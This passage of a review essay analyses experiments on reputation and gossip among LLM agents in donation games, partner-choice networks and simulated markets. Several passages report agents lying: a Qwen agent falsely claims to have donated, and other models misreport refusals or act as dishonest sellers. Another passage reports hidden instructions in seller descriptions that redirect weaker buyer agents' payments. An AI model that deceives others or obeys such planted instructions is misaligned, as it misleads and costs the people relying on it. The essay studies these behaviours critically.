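Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation in most models, which is true compared with groups that have no gossip. But compared with groups in which only recipients report, cooperation collapsed in Llama, Kimi and Qwen, and the average over all eight models fell from 0.86 to 0.58. Giving donors a way to lie seems to have made some models more willing to defect.

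In its first round, a Qwen agent kept its unit and claimed to have given it away. It expected the recipient to report the refusal, but reasoned that later agents would see two conflicting messages from agents with no track record and might not know which to believe.

The high honesty figures for most of the other models are weak evidence that they report refusals truthfully. A donor that gave has no reason to lie, so a model that usually gives will score well even if it lies whenever it refuses. GPT-4o mini told the truth in 91% of rounds, but it made false reports about as often as it refused. It may have been no more honest than Llama about its refusals, which matter most to an agent that depends on another's self-reports.

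Zhu and colleagues also argue that lying was short-sighted, because the models that lied earned less. But every agent in a group ran on the same model in this test. The Qwen agents earned nothing because they all refused to give, and they would have earned nothing whatever they said about it. To find out whether lying increases an agent's earnings, an experimenter would have to put one liar in a group of honest agents and compare its earnings with theirs.

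### Ones and zeros

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the written messages with a single digit. After each round, the recipient posted a 1 or a 0. The researchers told some groups in the prompt that 1 was positive and 0 negative, and gave other groups no explanation of the digits.

| Model | Digit, no agreed meaning | Digit, agreed meaning | Written message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
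| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| **Kimi K2** | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| **o4-mini** | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ***Average*** | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The o4-mini agents show why the unexplained digits did so badly. One donor refused to give because the signals were "uninterpreted" and so couldn't enforce reciprocity. Its recipient, also o4-mini, posted a 0 to mark the refusal and discourage others. Witnesses could guess the obvious meaning, but donors didn't count on others making the same guess. Reputation depends on what agents expect others to do with a signal, so interpreting it correctly in private isn't enough.

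Explaining the digits in one sentence restored most of the lost cooperation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits still can't replace written gossip, because four models cooperated less with digits than with messages. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Cooperation was lower by 0.13 to 0.17 for Llama, Gemini and Kimi and by 0.33 for Qwen, but their results varied so much between runs that chance could account for these gaps. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for o4-mini's rise from 0.20 to 0.99.

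A marketplace that gives agents numerical ratings should therefore tell every agent what the numbers measure, which end of the scale is good, and that all the others have been given the same explanation. Even then, a seller that turns away a known fraudster and a seller that cheats an honest customer could both receive a 0, whereas a written report can describe what happened. Models may also rely on numbers too readily, as some did with Kundu and colleagues' meaningless similarity scores.

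### Agents that choose their partners

ALIGN's agents have to deal with whomever they meet. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents in multi-agent systems (MASs) also decide whom to deal with again. Their system, RepuNet, starts with 20 agents that have no connections. After an encounter, each agent:

- describes the other agent's reputation in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1
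- updates its view of its own reputation in the same way
- decides whether to form, keep or cut a tie with the other agent, which determines whether it is willing to meet that agent again
- decides whether to gossip about the encounter

A longer version of the paper, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), describes the gossip in more detail. The gossiping agent picks a listener, rather than sending its message to everyone as in ALIGN. The listener rates the message on a five-point scale from very uncredible to very credible, based on the gossiper's own reputation and how much of the gossip the listener heard before was unreliable. It then revises its opinion of the agent the gossip is about and may cut an existing tie. It can't form a new tie through gossip alone, because ties require a meeting.

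Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet on GPT-4o mini in three settings, with five runs of each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are the same as in Jung and colleagues' games.
- **Energy saving:** Agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces energy use, which benefits the community but inconveniences them. They can change their decision after every five rounds of conversation.
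- **Investment:** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can keep to the agreement or break it.

The investment setting comes closest to testing honesty, because the trustee makes an explicit promise. The table shows the rate of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds, with parts of the system removed.

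| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| **No gossip** | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| **No reputations** | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| **Neither** | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

RepuNet made a very large difference in all three settings, but gossip contributed little. Removing gossip lowered the rates by 2 to 4 points, about as much as the margins of error. Agents that remembered how others had treated them and could leave bad partners did almost as well without hearing from third parties. Gossip without reputations seems to have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where it raised cooperation from 0.09 to 0.46, though results varied widely between runs. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without the reputation mechanism, but their table shows this only when they removed gossip as well.

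About 90% of the gossip in the energy setting was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say prefer to pass on bad news. But 85% of the agents had joined the programme by the end, so there may have been little to complain about. A bias toward praise would still make gossip less useful as a warning, which could help explain why it added so little.

### Whether the altruists did the work

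Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents planted in the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts did describe ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as "rational and self-interested" and often willing to gain at others' expense.

The objection doesn't explain the main result. The groups without RepuNet contained the same ten altruists, and their cooperation fell to 9%, so altruists alone weren't enough. With RepuNet, the group reached 93%. If each agent counts equally in that average, the self-interested agents must have cooperated about 86% of the time, even if every altruist always cooperated. If the average is over encounters, and self-interested agents lost their ties and played less, their rate could have been much lower.

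The result also doesn't seem limited to GPT-4o mini. The longer version reports that in the same experiment, cooperation was 0.95 with RepuNet and 0.10 without it for Qwen3 Plus, and 0.95 with it and 0.25 without it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The objection is stronger against the claim that reputation can create cooperation from nothing. Ten willing cooperators give a self-interested agent someone worth impressing from the first round, and their presence may have moved the group away from universal defection. ALIGN is better evidence on this claim because its prompts made every agent self-interested.

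RepuNet's prompts required agents to describe their own reputation after each encounter, which agents without the system did not have to do. That repeated reminder could have encouraged good behaviour even if no agent ever acted on another's score. To measure the reminder's effect, researchers could have agents write these assessments but hide them from all later decisions.

### Losing a partner instead of a favour

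A good reputation in RepuNet could lead others to cooperate more with an agent when they meet, or to keep it as a partner. Ren and colleagues report overall cooperation and the pattern of ties, but not how often agents cooperated with partners of high and low reputation. Their results therefore concern partner choice and can't provide a reputation gradient like the one Jung and colleagues measured.

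The network diagrams, which are snapshots from one run of each setting, show agents with high scores forming dense clusters and those with low scores ending up isolated. There can't have been many defectors left to isolate by the end, because 93% cooperation among 20 agents leaves only as many defections as one or two agents would produce if they always defected. Ren and colleagues also found that agents with better reputations cooperated more. That is to be expected when agents base the scores on each other's conduct, and it doesn't show that a high score brought better treatment.

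Cutting a tie is an easier decision than giving up points to punish someone. An agent that expects a partner to defect protects itself by leaving, so it only has to predict what the partner will do and doesn't need a sense of reciprocity. Leaving also avoids image scoring's problem with justified refusals, because an agent that cuts a tie hasn't defected against anybody.

Losing customers can hurt a seller as much as getting worse terms from them, but these two ways of rewarding honesty suit different markets. Exclusion works when buyers can find other sellers, though an honest seller gains business from it only if the customers who leave a cheat come to that seller. When a buyer has only one possible supplier, or a platform assigns the pairs, agents can't walk away, so a good record helps a seller only if agents cooperate more with sellers who have one.

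## Markets in which agents buy and sell

Zhu and colleagues ran their market for customised and standard orders with six sellers and six buyers, all using the same model. The agents trade in pairs, and the buyer either orders without knowing the quality of the part or refuses to buy. This table adds the buyer's payoffs to the seller's, which come first:

| | Customised order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
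| **Good part** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Bad part** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A buyer can expect to do better with a customised order if it thinks the chance of a good part is above one half. It can therefore use a seller's record only to predict whether the part will be good, as the investor in a trust game can use a record to predict repayment. In the groups with gossip, the buyer posts a public review after each sale.

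Zhu and colleagues write that buyers choose their sellers, but in the prompts they tell agents that buyers and sellers will be matched and that no pair will meet twice. The published returns correspond to six rounds, just enough for every buyer to meet every seller once. If the prompts are accurate, buyers couldn't choose their sellers, so a good record could bring a seller better orders but not more orders.

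### What reviews changed

The table shows results without reviews and then with them.

| Model | Good parts | Customised orders | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 17% → 71% | 19% → 46% | 1.13 → 1.22 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0% → 13% | 3% → 0% | 1.06 → 0.87 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0% → 35% | 19% → 20% | 1.29 → 1.04 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% → 80% | 1% → 35% | 0.96 → 0.81 |
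| **Kimi K2** | 26% → 99% | 15% → 38% | 1.05 → 0.76 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 11% → 99% | 8% → 95% | 1.06 → 1.91 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 20% → 67% | 1% → 62% | 0.81 → 1.50 |
| **o4-mini** | 82% → 83% | 27% → 72% | 0.72 → 1.61 |

With reviews, the share of good parts rose on average from 20% to 68%, and the share of customised orders from 12% to 46%. Buyers earned more with all eight models. Sellers earned less with four of them, although only GPT-4o mini's decline is clearly larger than the variation between runs. A good part costs the seller 1 more and a customised order brings in 2 more, so sellers earn more only if the share of customised orders rises by more than half as much as the share of good parts.

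Honesty can go unrewarded even when everyone can read about it. Kimi's sellers shipped good parts 99% of the time, yet buyers placed customised orders only 38% of the time and gave up 1 point with every standard order. GPT-4o mini's buyers placed no customised orders, so a seller that shipped them a good part earned nothing. The same model gave to nearly every recipient in the donation game.

Reviews changed how o4-mini agents behaved as buyers, but not as sellers. The sellers shipped good parts about 82% of the time even when nobody else would find out, which a self-interested seller should not do. The share of buyers who placed customised orders exceeded half only when there were reviews.

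A buyer's payoff depends on which orders brought good parts, so we can also work out whether o4-mini's buyers placed their customised orders with the right sellers. Without reviews, about 28% of good parts and 22% of bad parts went to customised orders, so buyers could hardly tell what they would get. With reviews, about 83% of good parts and 18% of bad parts did. A seller therefore earned about 1.7 on average when it shipped a good part and 1.4 when it shipped a bad one. Some of this difference could come from timing, if quality and customised orders both changed over the six rounds, but it suggests that buyers used the reviews well enough to make good parts more profitable to ship than bad ones.

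The results don't show how much of that was reward and how much was penalty. In the groups running DeepSeek in reasoning mode, 95% of orders were customised. The first round makes up a sixth of the orders, so at least 70% of first-round buyers must have placed customised orders with sellers that had no reviews. A good record could therefore raise that rate by at most 30 percentage points.

### How much a better rating is worth

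A shopping agent that compares several listings can reward a seller by choosing its product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied such choices with a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a good product for a typical person. They tested eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 versions of the page for each kind. In each version, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

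The table shows how each change, made alone, alters the chance that an agent chooses a product, starting from 10%. We calculated the figures for position and number of reviews from the study's estimates. The figures in brackets show the price rise or cut that would offset each change and keep sales the same.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
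| **Rating 0.1 stars higher** | 15.4% (+35%) | 20.3% (+67%) | 16.0% (+28%) |
| **Twice as many reviews** | 12.9% (+19%) | 15.6% (+37%) | 13.6% (+17%) |
| **Top row instead of bottom** | 27.4% (+113%) | 24.0% (+91%) | 13.5% (+17%) |
| **"Overall Pick" badge** | 24.3% (+92%) | 19.9% (+65%) | 42.6% (+138%) |
| **"Sponsored" label** | 8.9% (−8%) | 8.0% (−14%) | 7.9% (−11%) |

A rating a tenth of a star higher raises a seller's sales by at least half, but where the shop places the seller and whether it awards a badge can matter more. With Claude as the buyer, a seller in the bottom row would need a rating about a quarter of a star higher to match an otherwise identical rival in the top row. With Gemini as the buyer, a seller would need about a third of a star to make up for a rival's badge. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so the badges carried no information about quality.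 Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

A seller can also gain by rewriting its description. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword one product's title in each category, using only features the product really had. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buyer, 5.6 when GPT-4.1 was and 4.8 when Gemini was. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one mousepad gained almost 22 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. An honest seller with a slightly better rating could therefore lose that advantage to a rival with a better-written description.

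### When agents miss a better rating

Allouah and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which all eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated product 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and GPT-4.1 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. An agent picking at random would fail 88% of the time. In some explanations, agents treated all the products as the same or attributed the difference to a display error or an outdated listing. Mistakes were much rarer when ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.5.

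These results show that the effect of a rating depends on what else differs between the products. The estimates in the table imply that an agent would choose the better-rated of eight otherwise identical products only 19% to 25% of the time. But in the simpler test, the three models in the table chose it 71% to 100% of the time. They seem to use a small difference in ratings partly as a tiebreaker between otherwise identical products, and to give it less weight when prices and brands also vary.

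The customer's instructions also affect how much ratings count. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the weight on ratings fell by about half or more, and the weight on price at least tripled. We calculate from their estimates that a tenth of a star then offset a price difference of only 2% to 5%. A seller's excellent record may therefore count for very little with an agent told to find the cheapest option.

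These figures all concern product ratings, which measure buyers' satisfaction rather than the seller's honesty. A seller that honestly describes a mediocre stapler may have a lower rating than one that exaggerates the merits of a good one. Every product had a rating, so the experiment can't separate a reward for a good rating from a penalty for a bad one. The models are from 2025, and Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which might compare listings more carefully.

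### Whether one act of cheating would pay

The measured effect of ratings lets us estimate what a seller would lose by cheating. The example needs several assumptions:

- A thousand agents shop for the product, and 10% of them choose this seller's listing.
- An honest sale earns 2 and a dishonest one earns 3, as with customised orders in Zhu and colleagues' market.
- The seller has 100 reviews averaging 4.6 stars.
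- A buyer that gets a bad part leaves a one-star review, while honest sales leave the average unchanged.
- Agents see the exact average, and the estimated effect holds for very small changes in it.

If a seller with 100 sales raises its rating by 0.1 stars and its rivals don't, it makes 54 more sales with Claude, 103 more with GPT-4.1 and 60 more with Gemini. At 2 per sale, the extra sales are worth 108, 206 and 120. A seller without the better rating could add only 100 to its profit by cheating on all 100 of its orders, before counting the effect of any bad reviews.

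A single act of cheating has a smaller effect. One bad review lowers the average from 4.6 to about 4.56, with these results over the next thousand shoppers:

| Model | Chance of selection | Sales lost | Profit lost | Profit gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 8.5% | 15 | 29 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 7.6% | 24 | 47 | 1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 8.4% | 16 | 32 | 1 |

Under these assumptions, a seller that cheats once loses about 30 to 50 times what it gains. The seller would still lose money on average if only one in ten cheated buyers left a review.

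The result depends heavily on how the shop displays ratings, though. If it rounds them to one decimal place, agents see 4.6 stars both before and after the bad review, so the seller loses no sales. A second bad review lowers the average to 4.53, which appears as 4.5, and the seller then loses 36 to 54 sales per thousand shoppers. A seller that knows its exact average could cheat whenever one more bad review would not change the displayed rating.

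A bad review also hurts a seller less if the seller has a long record. If the seller had 10,000 reviews instead of 100, one bad review would lower its average by less than 0.0004 stars. Over the next thousand shoppers, the seller would lose about 0.3 to 0.5 in profit from the review and gain 1 from cheating, so cheating once would be profitable. A large seller would probably have many more future shoppers to lose, but the review would barely affect each one's choice.

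The gain from a better rating also depends on rivals' ratings. If all eight sellers raised their ratings by 0.1 stars, each would keep the same market share. Ratings can give a seller a reason to be more honest than its competitors, but they bring no extra sales in a market where every seller is honest. They still matter there because a seller that started cheating would lose customers to the others.

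### Taking the first offer

Shopping agents may not compare sellers at all if the sellers' agents contact them one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market from Microsoft, with agents that represent customers, restaurants and building contractors. For example, if a customer wants a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, the customer's agent searches for suitable restaurants, messages them, receives proposals and pays for one.

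The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business. They rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose the first proposal in every trial for at least one kind of business.

Bansal and colleagues warn that if agents accept the first proposal they receive, sellers would gain more by responding quickly than by improving what they offer. An honest seller's record can't help it if the agent has already bought from someone else. However, the three businesses in a companion test of search order were identical. If the businesses sending proposals were also identical, customers lost nothing by accepting the first one, and the agents might have waited if they'd had a reason to.

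A reputation could have supplied such a reason, but the market had no ratings or reviews. Bansal and colleagues mention these only as possible additions. The market was also static, so agents learned nothing from earlier purchases. The results show how agents choose when they have no independent record to check, so they don't establish whether agents would ignore one.

### Fake credentials and visible reputations

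Sellers in Magentic Marketplace could still make claims about themselves. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake credentials, such as restaurant awards they hadn't won, and gave others made-up reviews and customer numbers. They then counted the payments each business received.

When a business listed false awards or reviews, two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid it more often. GPT-4o was also vulnerable to manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Some businesses also hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions, which could redirect all of the weaker models' payments.

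GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested in both this study and Allouah and colleagues'. They strongly favoured products with a badge from the shop, but awards that a seller claimed for itself had little effect on their choices. That would be sensible if they trust a shop more than a seller, although the experiments differ in many other ways. It also doesn't show that they can recognise genuine reviews, because an agent that ignores every review would also resist fake ones.

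*Agent Bazaar* (2026) comes closer to a market where buyers can choose sellers by their records. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 time steps. One dishonest operator controls some of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. Buyers see a sample of the listings and decide whether to bid, and they rate the seller after a purchase.

When buyers could see reputations, honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But according to *Agent Bazaar*, buyers "do not exploit this gap systematically". The dishonest sellers nevertheless did badly:

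| Dishonest sellers | Their share of all sellers | Their share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **3 of 12** | 25% | Below 5% |
| **9 of 12** | 75% | 10–17% |

Each dishonest seller took in at most about a sixth as much as an honest one when the market had three dishonest sellers, and 4% to 7% as much when it had nine. If buyers weren't using reputations consistently, something else must explain much of the gap between honest and dishonest sellers. For example, buyers may have noticed suspicious descriptions or prices. Sellers that lie more convincingly might do better with the same buyers.

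Dishonesty also made buyers more cautious in general. Bids fell from about 10 per time step with three dishonest sellers to 6 with nine. The Skeptical Guardian, an extra set of safeguards for buyers, improved the results but did not eliminate deception. The study tested three buyer models and ran each condition three times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Other recent simulations differ in whether they draw the buyer's attention to reputation. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the prompt asks language-model buyers for the best value based on the listed attributes and price, and doesn't mention the seller's reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) warns buyers that advertisements may be misleading and instructs them to use seller ratings. Following this instruction shows that a buyer can use ratings, but not that it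 would look for them on its own. A company deploying a purchasing agent would also have to decide whether to mention reputation in its prompt.

### Trades with real stakes

Agents also traded real goods for people in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. Working in a channel on the company's messaging platform, Claude agents posted items for sale, made offers and closed deals without asking those people for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and one determined which goods people actually exchanged. A search for trials with real stakes found none that measured whether an agent's past conduct affected the terms it later received.
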